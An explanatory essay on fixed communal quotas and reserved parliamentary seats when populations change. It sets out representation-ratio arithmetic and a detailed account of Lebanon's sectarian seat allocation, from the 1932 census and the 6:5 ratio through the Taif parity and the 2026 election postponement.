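# Fixed communal quotas and reserved seats when populations change

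## Communal quotas, reserved seats and the arithmetic of population change

A communal quota is a share of seats, offices or jobs that the law sets aside for members of a named ethnic, religious or language community. More than thirty countries have quotas for minorities in electoral politics, according to Krook and O'Brien in *The Politics of Group Representation*, usually in the form of seats that only members of the minority may contest. Some states recalculate the shares as the population changes. Others write a number into a constitution or a treaty and keep it even as differences in birth rates and emigration change the communities' relative sizes. A frozen guarantee is a quota, seat number or land right that stays the same when population shares change. Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji and New Zealand have each had one. The question is how long a community can hold a share of power that its numbers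 no longer match, and what causes such an arrangement to end.

### The legal devices

A reserved seat is a seat in parliament that only members of a named community may fill, or that only they elect. *Explaining the Quality of Minority Representation Through Reserved Seat Design* (2014) treats who may stand and who may vote as separate choices. In Lebanon, each seat is reserved for a candidate from a particular religious community, but all voters in the district choose who fills it, so a Christian member of parliament may owe the seat to Muslim votes. Restricting who may vote ties the member more closely to the community, because only the community can vote the member out.

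A state that wants to restrict who votes for a community's members of parliament needs a communal roll, a separate list of that community's voters. Most countries that tried communal rolls have abandoned them, according to the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections. India dropped its separate electorates for Muslims, Sikhs and Christians at independence. Pakistan, Cyprus and Zimbabwe have also abandoned theirs, and Fiji voted without them in 2014. Candidates needed no votes from outside their own community, so they had little reason to seek any, and someone had to decide who belonged on which list. New Zealand still has a Māori roll, and Māori voters choose which roll to join.

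Parity gives two or more communities equal shares whatever their numbers, so by definition no census result can change those shares. Belgium's constitution gives half the federal ministries to Dutch speakers and half to French speakers (Stojanović, 2018, *Political marginalization of “Others” in consociational regimes*), although Dutch speakers are the majority.

A community veto is a community's power to block a law, either through an officeholder or through a separate majority of its own members of parliament. Belgian members of parliament must each declare a language, and the language groups can use an "alarm bell" procedure against measures that affect their vital interests. A veto can matter far more than a quota, because it lets a community with only a handful of seats block a law that every other member supports. Without a veto, even a community with 30 per cent of the seats loses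 every vote on which the other 70 per cent agree.

Guarantees may also be entrenched, which means that changing them takes more than an ordinary majority or is impossible. Where the protected community also holds a veto over amendments, its guarantee cannot be reduced without its consent. International guidance mostly favours temporary measures. The Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, summarises the standard as requiring that special measures for disadvantaged groups not outlive their objectives. The *Report on Electoral Law and Electoral Administration in Europe* accepts reserved seats for a transition but doubts their long-term value. Negotiators seldom follow this advice. *Ethnic Power Sharing* (Horowitz 2014) argues that this is because a minority strong enough to demand guarantees will not agree to an expiry date. South Africa's interim constitution of 1994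 did give minorities a few guarantees for a limited time, an exception Horowitz attributes to unusual conditions.

### Why states adopt them

In most democracies, the losers of an election can hope to win the next one because some voters change their minds. Where people vote by community, few do, so a minority can expect to lose for as long as it remains a minority. Most demands for guarantees come from fear of that permanent defeat. They tend to succeed when a colonial power is leaving, as in Cyprus, where Britain backed the Turkish Cypriot case for guarantees in 1959–60, or when a war must end, as in Bosnia, where the United States drafted the guarantees that Serbs and Croats demanded in 1995. Agarin and McCullogh (2022) find that in most cases the main motive for dividing government among communities was to stop or prevent violence.

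Majorities want majority rule. Horowitz infers that they accept guarantees for minorities only when they are temporarily weak, often after long violence, and may abandon those guarantees once they recover. If that is right, the agreed share reflects the balance of strength at signing at least as much as a headcount. Theories of bargaining under shifting power develop this point. The comparative survey *Ethnic quotas and ethnic representation worldwide* points in a similar direction. In its initial exploration, the form of ethnic quotas varied more with regime type than with ethnic demography.

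Such bargains are also rare. Horowitz counted 78 countries that had at least one serious incident of ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010. Even on a generous definition, only about 20 of them adopted interethnic power-sharing in central government that was meant to last. Just nine of those arrangements lasted more than five years, so any study of long-lived guarantees leaves out the many that ended early.

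### The argument over power-sharing

Quotas and vetoes are usually parts of a larger design. Power-sharing constitutions, which political scientists also call consociational, divide government among communities through quotas, joint cabinets, self-rule and vetoes. Their best-known advocate is the political scientist Arend Lijphart. In *The Evolution of Consociational Theory and Consociational Practices, 1965-2000* (2002), he credits the economist Arthur Lewis with inventing the model in 1965 as a remedy for the winner-takes-all constitutions that West African states had inherited from their colonial rulers. Lijphart and his European colleagues instead derived their theory from practices already in use in the Netherlands, Belgium, Switzerland, Austria and Lebanon.

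The theory is roughly that if elections cannot rotate power between communities, every large community must have a place in the government at the same time. Each should run its own affairs where it can, in schooling for instance, so that the communities have fewer questions to fight over in central government. Seats and public jobs should be shared in proportion to each community's population. A minority also needs a veto on matters it regards as vital, because a place in the cabinet is worth little if the other members can always outvote the minority. Lijphart concedes that a cohesive majority in firm control of the state can also keep a divided country quiet for a time. Northern Ireland stayed quiet that way for four decades, until civil war broke out in the late 1960s.

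Lijphart lists nine conditions that favour the success of power-sharing and singles out two as the most important: no community forms a majority, and the communities are roughly equal economically. The first condition can cease to hold as the population changes. Two communities of equal size can sign a power-sharing constitution in the best of circumstances, but a generation or two later one may have become a clear majority with much less reason to share power.

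Horowitz objects that guarantees harden the divisions they are supposed to manage. A politician whose seat depends on one community must fear that rivals within it will call any compromise a sell-out. Each side can block the other's demands, so the government stalls on the questions the settlement was meant to resolve. The majority grows restless, but the minority holds on to its protections for fear of something worse, so the arrangement becomes very difficult to amend. Horowitz prefers electoral rules that make candidates seek votes outside their own community. Nigeria, for example, requires a winning presidential candidate to have support across two-thirds of its states.

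The evidence for this objection is mixed. *The State of Consociationalism in Lebanon* supports it, arguing that under French rule Lebanese elites imposed a picture of closed, uniform religious communities on a society with many other divisions, then used that picture to justify their own hold on the state. In the Netherlands and Austria, however, secularisation and a growing white-collar middle class dissolved the old blocs after the Second World War, despite power-sharing. Horowitz replies that those blocs rested on religion and class, which people can leave more easily than an ethnic group. That is a fair reply, though it shifts some of the blame from the guarantees to the kind of division. His own remedy, in which parties pool votes across communities, also has problems. In Malaysia, his main example, the Malay partner in the coalition gradually redrew the constituencies in favour of Malay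 voters. Nobody has yet added a vote-pooling electoral system to an existing power-sharing constitution, so its effect there is unknown.

### Naming the groups, or letting voters form them

Part of the dispute can be resolved by asking who decides which groups count. The political scientists John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary distinguish corporate power-sharing, in which the law names the communities and gives each its share, from liberal power-sharing, which rewards whatever groups voters choose to form at elections. Lijphart makes the same distinction between "pre-determined" and "self-determined" groups. Stojanović counts six corporate systems: Belgium, Bosnia, Burundi, Lebanon, Northern Ireland and South Tyrol. All six have citizens who refuse to choose a named group or who belong to none, such as Jews and Roma in Bosnia, who may not stand for the presidency.

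The liberal form adjusts to population change without renegotiation. Under proportional representation, a community that grows and votes together wins more seats at the next election. Lijphart (2004) puts this electoral system first among his recommendations in *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies*. He has come to favour self-determined groups, and Stojanović reports that he finds seven advantages in them and one genuine drawback, which is that they rule out giving a minority more seats than its numbers would earn. That drawback is likely to outweigh all seven advantages for a community that expects to shrink.

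Frozen guarantees keep appearing despite scholarly advice against them, partly because of when they are negotiated. The political scientist Allison McCulloch writes that the corporate form of power-sharing "freezes a particular inter-group configuration in time". But she also notes that negotiators usually meet when communal identities are at their most bitter, and that groups in that position are unlikely to settle for less than a guaranteed share. Flexible power-sharing also carries risks. *Iraq's Constitution of 2005* traces part of Iraq's turmoil to a constitution whose power-sharing was both liberal and temporary.

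A corporate system need not freeze each group's share, however. South Tyrol names its three language groups in law and fixes the formula for dividing public jobs among them, but it recalculates their shares from census declarations.

### The representation ratio

The representation ratio measures how far a fixed share has drifted from proportionality. It is a community's share of seats or posts divided by its share of the population. A ratio of 1 is proportional, and a ratio above 1 means the community has more seats or posts than its population share would give it.

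Suppose two communities begin at 50:50, and a constitution gives each half the seats for good. One grows at 1 per cent a year and the other at 2.5 per cent. Only the gap of 1.5 percentage points matters for their shares. With continuous growth, the faster community after t years is e^(0.015t) times the size of the slower one, so the slower community's share of the population is 1 / (1 + e^(0.015t)). After 40 years the exponent is 0.6, the faster community is 1.82 times as large, and the slower one has fallen to 35.4 per cent of the population. Its half of the seats now gives a ratio of 0.50 / 0.354, or 1.41. (Compounding once a year instead gives 35.7 per cent and 1.40.)

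| Years | Slower group's share of population | Its ratio | Faster group's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 42.6% | 1.17 | 0.87 |
| 40 | 35.4% | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 23.1% | 2.16 | 0.65 |

The imbalance grows slowly at first. After 20 years, a politician could still describe the arrangement as roughly fair. After 80 years, the slower-growing community has more than three times as many seats per head as the faster-growing one.

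The same clause also guarantees half the seats to the faster-growing community, but it now limits that community to half. A fixed quota that at first protects a small minority can come to limit it even more, with no change to the text. If a minority starts with 10 per cent of the people and a fixed 10 per cent of the seats, and outgrows everyone else by the same 1.5 points a year, after 40 years it makes up 16.8 per cent of the population and its ratio of seat share to population share is 0.59.

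Whether a fixed number of seats caps a community's representation depends on how the rest of the chamber is filled. If the law allots every seat to some group, one community can be overrepresented only if another is underrepresented. If members of the minority can also win ordinary seats, the reserved seats are only a minimum. The ACE Project notes that after New Zealand adopted proportional representation, the general rolls returned twice as many Māori members as the Māori roll did. A ratio calculated from the reserved seats alone would therefore have badly understated Māori representation.

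The ratio has other limits. It does not account for vetoes, and it depends on whom one counts, because a community that grows through births has many children and its share of the voters lags behind its share of the population. It also describes only one community at a time, which is why Ruedin, in *Ethnic Group Representation in a Cross-National Comparison*, uses a different score to compare 95 countries. He adds up the gaps between each group's share of the population and its share of parliament, halves the total and subtracts it from 1, so a perfect match scores 1. The two communities above score 0.85 after 40 years. That score would be the same whichever community had the surplus, so the ratio is more useful for studying guarantees. Ruedin also finds that most ethnic minorities have fewer seats than their numbers would warrant, and that over-represented groups, such as the Hungarians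 in Slovenia, are uncommon.

### Unequal by design, by drift, or by an unknown amount

A ratio can be far from 1 without any population change. In 1960, Cyprus gave Turkish Cypriots 30 per cent of civil service posts when they were about 18 per cent of the people, a ratio of 1.67 from the start. The negotiators knew the population figures when they chose that share. Attributing the breakdown of such a guarantee to population change requires evidence that the ratio moved afterwards, or that people expected it to.

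The 50:50 example differs because its terms were proportional when the parties signed. The faster-growing community can say that it agreed to equal shares for equal numbers and never to the present arrangement. The slower-growing one can answer that the whole purpose of a fixed share was to protect it against being outnumbered, and that a guarantee that shrank with its share of the population would have been worth little. Both readings are plausible, and the text of a constitution will often not settle which one the signatories intended.

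Lebanon has held no official census since 1932. The number of seats reserved for each religious community is public, but its share of the population can only be estimated, and many of the estimates come from interested parties. There are therefore no agreed figures for judging whether a community's seats match its population. A new census would show how much each community could gain or lose from renegotiating the allocation of seats, so those who fear the result have a strong reason to prevent one.

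## Lebanon: seats shared out by a 1932 census

Lebanon took a census early in 1932, under French rule, and has never repeated it. France had created the country in its present borders in 1920 by joining Mount Lebanon, where at least two-thirds of the people were Christian, to coastal cities and farming districts that were mostly Muslim. Christians and Muslims each made up about half of the enlarged state. The Maronites, the largest Christian community, belonged to an eastern church in communion with Rome and had long looked to France for protection. Most Muslims were Sunni or Shia. Lebanese law also groups the Druze, whose religion grew out of Shia Islam, with the Muslims.

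The constitution of 1926 divided power among these communities, usually called sects, in proportion to their numbers. Henry de Jouvenel, the French high commissioner, considered this clause temporary because he still hoped to give mostly Muslim territory to Syria and leave Lebanon with a clear Christian majority. The border did not change, and the clause became the basis of the political system.

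### Who counted as Lebanese

The main difficulty was whether to count emigrants. About a quarter of Mount Lebanon's people had left for the Americas, Europe and Egypt in the decades before the First World War, mainly because the silk trade was failing, and most of them were Christian. In the earlier census of 1921, officials had counted only emigrants who paid taxes in Lebanon, about 40 per cent of all emigrants. This compromise raised the Christian share from 50.8 to 53.4 per cent (Jaulin 2009, *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat*).

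Muslim notables themselves asked for the 1932 census. The Sunni deputy Abdallah Beyhum introduced bills for one in 1930 and 1931, hoping that new figures would bring a more even division of power. The counting was fairly chaotic. Some Muslim leaders urged Shia and Druze to register as Sunnis, while others, who rejected the new state altogether, asked officials to register them as Syrians. When the results came out, the Maronite patriarch complained that the lists included Iraqis, Syrians and Palestinians, while Muslim leaders objected to the inclusion of Christian Armenian refugees from Turkey.

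The 1923 Treaty of Lausanne, which settled the affairs of the former Ottoman Empire, set the rules for emigrants. Ottoman subjects received the nationality of the country where they lived. Those living abroad had two years to choose the nationality of their country of origin, without having to move back. The census therefore sorted emigrants by whether they had left before or after 30 August 1924, when Lebanese nationality came into being, and by whether they paid tax.

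People who had stayed in the country could fare worse. *The Lebanese census of 1932 revisited* (Maktabi 1999) finds that an unknown number of people whose families had lived there for generations were not counted and so never received nationality. Under the census decree, Bedouin counted as Lebanese only if they normally spent more than six months a year in the country, and many Sunni Bedouin could not prove that they did. Courts later treated parts of the decree as citizenship law, so the grandchildren of someone left out in 1932 could be stateless.

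The official journal published these results, which Jaulin reproduces:

| Community | Share of 793,396 residents | Share of 254,987 registered emigrants | Share of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maronites | 28.7% | 48.4% | 33.5% |
| Greek Orthodox | 9.7% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| Greek Catholics | 5.9% | 11.6% | 7.3% |
| Armenians | 4.0% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Other Christians | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| **All Christians** | **50.0%** | **84.7%** | **58.5%** |
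| Sunnis | 22.4% | 6.7% | 18.6% |
| Shia | 19.5% | 4.5% | 15.9% |
| Druze | 6.7% | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| **All Muslims** | **48.7%** | **14.7%** | **40.4%** |

The number of Christian residents was 248 more than half the total. Christians outnumbered Muslims by 10,477, and the remaining residents were Jews or people of no stated sect.

Maktabi argues that Muslims had been the majority since the state began, so there was "no demographic rationale for Christian political dominance". On this view, the census rules produced the Christian majority. Jaulin disputes some of the supporting detail, including Maktabi's claim that the rules let emigrants get round the treaty's option procedure. Jaulin also disputes the historian Kaïs Firro's claim that Christians would have been a minority without emigrants, which seems to rest on confusing emigrants with people who were only temporarily absent.

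Even so, the published figures largely support Maktabi. Christians had a comfortable majority only when emigrants were counted. Their tiny majority among residents depended on the 31,992 Armenians, without whom Muslims would have been 50.8 per cent of residents and Christians 47.9. Adding about 10,500 uncounted Muslims would also have erased the Christian lead. Nobody knows whether there were that many, and a state may have good reasons to naturalise refugees. But the result among residents was so close that slightly different, still defensible rules could have reversed it.

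### From the count to the 6:5 ratio

The high commissioner suspended the constitution soon after the results appeared and kept Charles Debbas on as president. To draw Muslim leaders into politics, Debbas reduced the weight given to emigrants. Those who had left before August 1924 would receive nationality only if they returned for good. From 1934, officials calculated each sect's seats from electoral lists that included emigrants only if they paid tax. To distribute public jobs, the government used a count of 875,252 people, close to the combined number of residents and emigrants who had left after August 1924. Christians made up 53.3 per cent of that count and Muslims 45.5 per cent.

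Many accounts derive the later ratio of six Christian seats to five Muslim ones directly from the census. *Religious Groups In Lebanon* (2009), for example, gives a population of 793,246 with a Christian majority of 6 to 5, although the two groups were almost equal in number among residents. Jaulin instead traces the ratio to a dispute in the summer of 1943, as French rule was ending. Ayoub Tabet, the interim head of state, put every emigrant who had opted for Lebanese nationality on the electoral lists and allotted 32 seats to Christians and 22 to Muslims, compared with 22 and 20 in the previous chamber.

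Muslim leaders threatened to boycott the election and turned to Egypt and Iraq for support. The Egyptian prime minister and the French general Georges Catroux agreed on 29 seats to 24, which matched the population once those emigrants were left out. Edward Spears, the British representative, then suggested 30 to 25, or six to five, until a new census could settle the question of the emigrants. Lebanon never held that census, and the ratio lasted 46 years.

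How fair it was at the start depends on who belongs in the denominator. With 30 of 55 seats for Christians, the representation ratios on the 1932 figures are:

| Population counted | Christian ratio | Muslim ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Residents only | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| The government's count of 875,252 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Residents and all registered emigrants | 0.93 | 1.12 |

Debbas had adjusted the government's count to make an agreement possible, and the settlement looks almost perfectly proportional when measured against that count. Jaulin concludes more broadly that politicians can shape population figures to fit a political consensus, as well as basing a consensus on the figures.

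During the same summer the Maronite leader Béchara al-Khoury and the Sunni leader Riad al-Solh reached a wider, unwritten agreement, the National Pact. Christians would accept independence from France, and Muslims would accept a Lebanon separate from Syria. Al-Khoury became president and al-Solh prime minister. Although no article of the constitution reserves these offices, by convention the president has since been a Maronite, the prime minister a Sunni and the speaker of parliament a Shia, with brief exceptions.

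Parliament grew and shrank over the following decades, but its number of seats was always a multiple of eleven. In the 99-seat parliament elected in 1972, Christians held 54 seats and Muslims held 45. The presidency mattered more than this nine-seat difference because the president chose the prime minister and could dissolve parliament, and the office could not be divided between the communities as seats were.

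### Why no census has followed

Al-Khoury put off a new census throughout his presidency, which ended in 1952. He ruled out any change to the 6:5 ratio, citing the outcry over Tabet's attempt. In 1946 a Sunni movement, the Najjadeh, pressed for a census. Pierre Gemayel, who led the Phalanges, a mainly Maronite party, was willing to hold one but wanted it to include emigrants, arguing that most of them owned property in Lebanon, paid tax on it and had as much right as anyone to be counted.

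According to Country Studies, Maronites also feared they would lose their privileges under a Muslim majority. A census on Muslim terms threatened the ratio, and counting all the emigrants, as Christians wanted, would have revived the quarrel of 1943. Keeping the old figures was the only option that required no negotiation.

Lebanon's statistics office publishes figures by age and region, but an official there told L'Orient Today that it is "not allowed" to count by sect. Rabih Haber, who runs a polling company in Beirut, says the company has a complete count of Lebanese citizens, down to individual buildings. Haber refused to show it to a reporter from The Nation (*In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement*).

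Unlike entrenchment, refusing to hold a census protects guaranteed seats without a supermajority or a court. The cabinet only has to fail to act. Without a census, those who want a change must first win an argument over the numbers, and their opponents can always produce different ones. The lack of a count also causes problems that have little to do with seats. mmfidawla's *Census of Residents* (2021), a political movement's case for a new count, cites the Covid-19 vaccination campaign, which the state had to plan without knowing how many people lived in the country.

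### What the later estimates are worth

Fanack reports a 1956 population estimate of 1.41 million, about 54 per cent Christian and 44 per cent Muslim. Later figures all show a Muslim majority. The Monthly's *The Lebanese and Their Sects* gives 4.57 million registered citizens in 2006, 35.4 per cent of them Christian and 64.6 per cent Muslim. Voter lists appeared briefly on the interior ministry's website in 2016, and *The Economist* calculated from them that 29 per cent of voters were Shia, 28 per cent Sunni and 21 per cent Maronite. Annahar's *New report reveals substantial demographic changes in Lebanon* (2019) says that the number of Christians had grown by 174.5 per cent since 1932 and the number of Muslims by 785.1 per cent. Applied to the 1932 totals, including emigrants, those growth rates imply that Christians are now about 31 per cent of citizens.

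Najib Mikati, as caretaker prime minister, put the Christian share at a much lower 19.4 per cent. The historian Alexandre Abi Younes told L’Orient Today that this was far from the truth and that the share was around 35 per cent.

None of these is a count of the people living in Lebanon. The registers include citizens abroad, and *The Population of Lebanon* notes that families are recorded in their ancestral village, wherever they now live. Voter lists leave out everyone under 21. Some published calculations also contain errors. The Monthly reports that the Maronites grew by 286 per cent between 1932 and 2006, but its 1932 figures leave out emigrants for the Maronites and include them for the Sunnis and Shia. With emigrants included for all three, the Maronites grew by about 150 per cent, the Sunnis by 588 and the Shia by 700. A later article in The Monthly says Christians were 65 per cent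 of the population in 1932, which no version of the census supports.

Still, sources with quite different interests estimate that Muslims are a large majority of citizens. The registered figures for 1932 and 2006 imply that the Muslim population grew about 1.3 percentage points a year faster than the Christian population, through the combined effect of births, emigration and naturalisation. If that gap had been constant, Muslims would have overtaken Christians on the registers in about 1960. The gap surely varied, but this gives a rough idea of the balance when the war began.

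### Did population change cause the war of 1975?

In 1986, during the civil war, the Israeli demographer Arnon Soffer called demography the core of Lebanese politics. He argued that Christians had become a minority and that the division of power no longer reflected the population. Jaulin reports that the political scientist Elizabeth Picard has criticised this "demographic obsession", arguing that Lebanon never had majority rule and that a numerical adjustment could not repair its system.

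Demographic change explains much of the constitutional dispute. In 1975, an alliance of left-wing and mainly Muslim parties under the Druze leader Kamal Jumblatt demanded an end to sectarian seats. Many Maronites thought that any concession would lead to majority rule, and some had begun to arm. Neither position would have made much sense if the 1932 proportions had still held.

It explains the timing of the war less well. On the constant-growth assumption, Christians were still about 45 per cent of registered citizens in 1975, giving them a representation ratio of 1.21. The imbalance has been larger for most of the time since the war ended, without another war on that scale, though the presence of Syrian troops until 2005 may be part of the reason. A shorter civil war also broke out in 1958, when the available estimate still showed a Christian majority. That conflict was over whether President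 Camille Chamoun would seek another term and whether Lebanon should side with the West or with Nasser's Egypt.

Palestinian armed groups explain the timing much better. About 100,000 Palestinians had fled to Lebanon in 1948. In 1969 the army's commander signed an agreement in Cairo that let Palestinian fighters operate from Lebanese territory. The leaders of the Palestine Liberation Organization moved to Beirut after Jordan drove the organization out in 1970–71. Israel retaliated on Lebanese soil, and Lebanese politicians split over whether the army should restrain the fighters. The war is usually dated from 13 April 1975, when Phalangist gunmen killed more than twenty Palestinians on a bus in a Beirut suburb, after an attack outside a nearby church.

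This explanation still depends partly on population, though. That many armed foreigners would have been dangerous in any country, but most of these refugees were Sunni, and Lebanon's Christian leaders feared that making them citizens, and therefore voters, would destroy the ratio.

The weakness of the state made it hard to contain the fighting. Sunni prime ministers would not send the army against the Palestinians, and Maronite presidents could not do so without their agreement. In early 1976 the army broke up along sectarian lines. Power-sharing was partly to blame because it let each side stop the government from acting, but each side would have had that power whatever the population figures were.

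Poverty gave the Shia, another large group, reason to reject the existing order. Many had left the neglected south and the Bekaa for the suburbs of Beirut, and in 1974 the cleric Musa al-Sadr founded a Movement of the Deprived to demand schools, roads and a fairer share of public jobs. The Shia were also the fastest-growing community, which gives the demographic account some support. But they blamed Sunni and Shia notables as much as Christians, and changing the ratio of Christian to Muslim seats would not have provided the roads they demanded.

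Outside powers then prolonged the war. Syria intervened in 1976, at first to save the Christian militias from defeat, and Israel invaded in 1978 and 1982. By the late 1980s, some of the worst fighting was within communities, so it could not have been about the balance between Christians and Muslims. The Shia movements Amal and Hezbollah fought each other, as did rival Maronite forces.

The best evidence that the seat ratio was not the main cause of the war comes from its first year. In February 1976 President Suleiman Frangieh, a Maronite, announced a Syrian-backed reform programme that offered Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats. Jumblatt's alliance rejected it as too little, and the fighting continued. More than thirteen years later the parties settled on the same equal division. Population change had made the old bargain hard to defend, but equal seats did not bring peace until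 the military and regional situation had also changed. Finding out whether population shifts make war more likely in general requires comparing many countries.

### What Taif changed and what it promised

In October 1989, surviving members of the parliament elected in 1972 met in the Saudi city of Taif and agreed on terms to end the war. Parliament would be half Christian and half Muslim. The agreement provided for 108 seats, and a 1992 law raised the number to 128, or 64 for each side.

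Giving Christians and Muslims equal shares of seats corrected only part of the imbalance. Around 1989, Christians were probably close to 40 per cent of citizens. Under the old 6:5 division, the ratio of their share of seats to their share of citizens would have been about 1.34, and parity reduced it to about 1.23. The ratio had been roughly the same when the war began, and it has been rising again since parity was introduced.

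The transfer of executive power was a larger change. Before the war the president held that power, assisted by ministers he chose. The amended constitution gives it to the cabinet as a whole, half of whose members must be Christian. The president must now appoint the prime minister preferred by a majority of members of parliament, and two-thirds of the cabinet must approve major decisions. The speaker's term rose from one year to four. The Maronites kept the presidency, as in the 1943 settlement, but because a single office could not be divided by a ratio, the renegotiation greatly reduced its power instead.

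Taif also described parity as temporary. The constitution now lists abolishing political sectarianism as a basic national goal. It requires parliament to form a national committee, headed by the president, to propose how to achieve this. Once voters have elected the first parliament without sectarian seats, a senate is to represent the religious communities, with powers limited to major national questions.

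No such committee has ever met. Every election since 1992 has used sectarian seats, though they were meant to be temporary, and there is no senate. Politicians still propose one. Tayyar's October 2026 report, *الانتخابات... تمديد جديد في الأفق؟*, mentions it among the ideas attached to the latest review of the electoral law. The promise had no deadline, and it left the decision to members of parliament who owe their seats to the quota. Communities would also have to give up their seats in the existing chamber before gaining the senate's protection, and they have little reason to trust that it will follow.

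### Who gets the seats inside each half

The 64 seats on each side are divided again by sect. Taif called for proportional shares within each half, but without a census, parliament settled on fixed numbers. The table compares those numbers with The Monthly's figures for registered citizens in 2006.

| Sect | Seats | Share of seats | Share of citizens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maronite | 34 | 26.6% | 19.2% | 1.38 |
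| Greek Orthodox | 14 | 10.9% | 6.8% | 1.61 |
| Greek Catholic | 8 | 6.3% | 4.5% | 1.40 |
| Armenian Orthodox | 5 | 3.9% | 2.3% | 1.70 |
| Other Christians | 3 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 0.91 |
| **All Christians** | **64** | **50.0%** | **35.4%** | **1.41** |
| Sunni | 27 | 21.1% | 29.2% | 0.72 |
| Shia | 27 | 21.1% | 29.2% | 0.72 |
| Druze | 8 | 6.3% | 5.4% | 1.15 |
| Alawite | 2 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.91 |
| **All Muslims** | **64** | **50.0%** | **64.6%** | **0.77** |

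Christians had about 1.8 times as many seats per head as Muslims. If Christians are now 31 per cent of citizens, their share of seats is about 1.6 times their share of the population. Sunnis and Shia bear the whole Muslim shortfall, while the Druze and the Alawites, a small community in the north, have more seats than they would under a proportional division.

Within each half, however, the division is fairly close to proportional. Sharing the Muslim seats by the 2006 figures would give Sunnis and Shia about 29 each and the Druze five or six. The equality between Sunnis and Shia is more delicate. Their registered numbers differed by only 3,142 in 2006, but a census would almost certainly show that one group is larger. Some Muslim politicians therefore also have a reason to avoid a census, even though Muslims as a whole would seem to gain from one.

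These ratios also overstate Christian power. Picard found that the constituencies of 1992 and 1996 left most Christian members dependent on Muslim voters, so holding half the seats did not give Christian parties a blocking minority. In 2009 the seat for the smallest Christian churches was in a Beirut district where about 65 per cent of registered voters were Sunni. Jaulin notes in *Lebanese Politics of Nationality and Emigration* (2006) that large mixed constituencies usually favour the local majority's candidates. Lebanese parties therefore fight hard over district boundaries even though the sectarian totals are fixed.

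### Doha: a veto without new seats

The next renegotiation, the Doha Agreement, did not change how the seats were shared out. In May 2008 the cabinet moved against the private telephone network of Hezbollah, the Shia party and armed movement. Within days, Hezbollah and its allies seized much of west Beirut. The rival parties then met in Qatar and signed the agreement, which ended an eighteen-month political crisis.

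The parties agreed on a cabinet of 30 ministers, with 16 from the parliamentary majority, 11 from the opposition and three named by the new president. Major decisions needed a two-thirds vote, so the opposition's 11 ministers could block them. The parties also agreed to hold the 2009 election in smaller districts, which let Christian voters decide more of the Christian seats.

The Nation describes the Doha agreement as giving more power to the Shia constituencies that Hezbollah represents. That is broadly right, but the veto belonged to an alliance that also included Michel Aoun's Free Patriotic Movement, then the largest Christian party. The number of seats reserved for the Shia stayed at 27 out of 128 from 1992 to 2009. Hezbollah used weapons and alliances to gain power that the quota had not given the Shia, without any new population figures.

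### Nationality as a way of controlling the ratio

Lebanon shares out political power by sect, so it has reason to watch who becomes a citizen. Under a 1925 decree, nationality passes through the father. A Lebanese woman who marries a foreigner cannot pass hers on to their children, except in unusual cases, though the foreign wife of a Lebanese man can become a citizen. The sectarian balance helps to explain why campaigns to change this rule have failed. Opponents say that many of the new citizens would be the children of Palestinian or Syrian fathers, most of them Muslim. The balance did not create the rule, however, and Jaulin points out that inheriting nationality through the father was common across the Middle East.

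Jaulin (2014), in *Citizenship, migration, and confessional democracy in Lebanon*, finds no major reform of citizenship since 1924. Foreign residents gain nationality through occasional political decisions rather than settled rules. The largest such decision, a decree in June 1994, naturalised 153,452 people. Marriages and births later raised the number to 202,527, of whom The Monthly classes 78.5 per cent as Muslim. In *Whether Bedouins born in Lebanon are entitled to Lebanese citizenship*, Canada's refugee board quotes the director of a Lebanese human rights group as saying that the decree had no eligibility standards. The website of the Lebanese Forces, a Christian party, put the number of new citizens at around 450,000, more than double The Monthly's figure.

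Christian parties have pursued the opposite remedy, restoring nationality to the descendants of emigrants, and parliament passed a law to do this in November 2015. Applicants must show that they or a male relative on their father's side appear in the registers of the 1920s or the emigrant register of 1932. A man in São Paulo may therefore claim citizenship through a paternal grandfather who left before Lebanon existed. A child may be unable to claim it through her mother, even if she has always lived in Beirut.

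Others have no nationality, some because their families were missing from the 1932 lists. A study cited by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, put the number of stateless people in Lebanon at about 27,000, against earlier estimates of 80,000 to 200,000. None of these rules changes the 64:64 division, but they matter because politicians expect that it may one day be renegotiated and want their community to be as large as possible if it is.

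### The election due in May 2026

Lebanon was due to elect a new parliament in May 2026. On 2 March, Hezbollah opened fire on Israel after an airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader, and Lebanon was at war within days. On 9 March, parliament voted to extend its own term by two years, to May 2028, by 76 votes to 41, with four abstentions (L'Orient Today, 2026). More than half a million people had already fled their homes, according to Naharnet's *Parliament postpones legislative elections by two years* (2026).

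The main Christian parties accepted a delay but wanted a shorter one. The Lebanese Forces, the Phalanges and the Free Patriotic Movement voted against the extension, and Hezbollah's 13 members voted for it. The Constitutional Council unanimously rejected appeals on 7 April but urged an earlier vote if conditions allow, according to International IDEA's *Parliamentary elections postponed by two years until 2028* (2026). By October, Beirut newspapers were discussing a further extension to 2030, though Libnanews' *Prolonger le Parlement jusqu’en 2030 ?* (2026) found no decision or political agreement behind the idea.

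There is little sign that population figures played any part in the delay. The war justified some postponement, and Lebanese parliaments have often extended their own terms. The one elected in 1972 sat for twenty years, and the one elected in 2009 for nine. But a guarantee of seats is worth less to a community when it cannot vote to fill them. The postponement left parity intact, yet Christian parties lost the vote on the election date even though half the chamber is reserved for their community.

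The postponement also prolongs the oldest dispute, which is over emigrants. Ten proposals to change the electoral law were under discussion in October, and Libnanews' *Législatives* (2026) lists the votes of Lebanese abroad among the issues. The dispute over emigrants, which in 1943 was about how many seats each community should have, is now about which candidates will fill them.

### Parity as a promise not to count

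Lebanese politicians often describe Taif as an agreement to stop counting, a phrase associated with the Sunni prime minister Rafic Hariri. Under the 6:5 ratio, Christians held more seats because they were supposed to be more numerous, so births and emigration affected their claim to those seats. Equal shares have a different justification, that neither community should rule the other. Jadaliyya, which is critical of the arrangement, interprets Taif as declaring Lebanon the homeland of all its communities "no matter what the demographics are". If that is the agreement, a representation ratio of 1.41 does not show that anyone has broken it.

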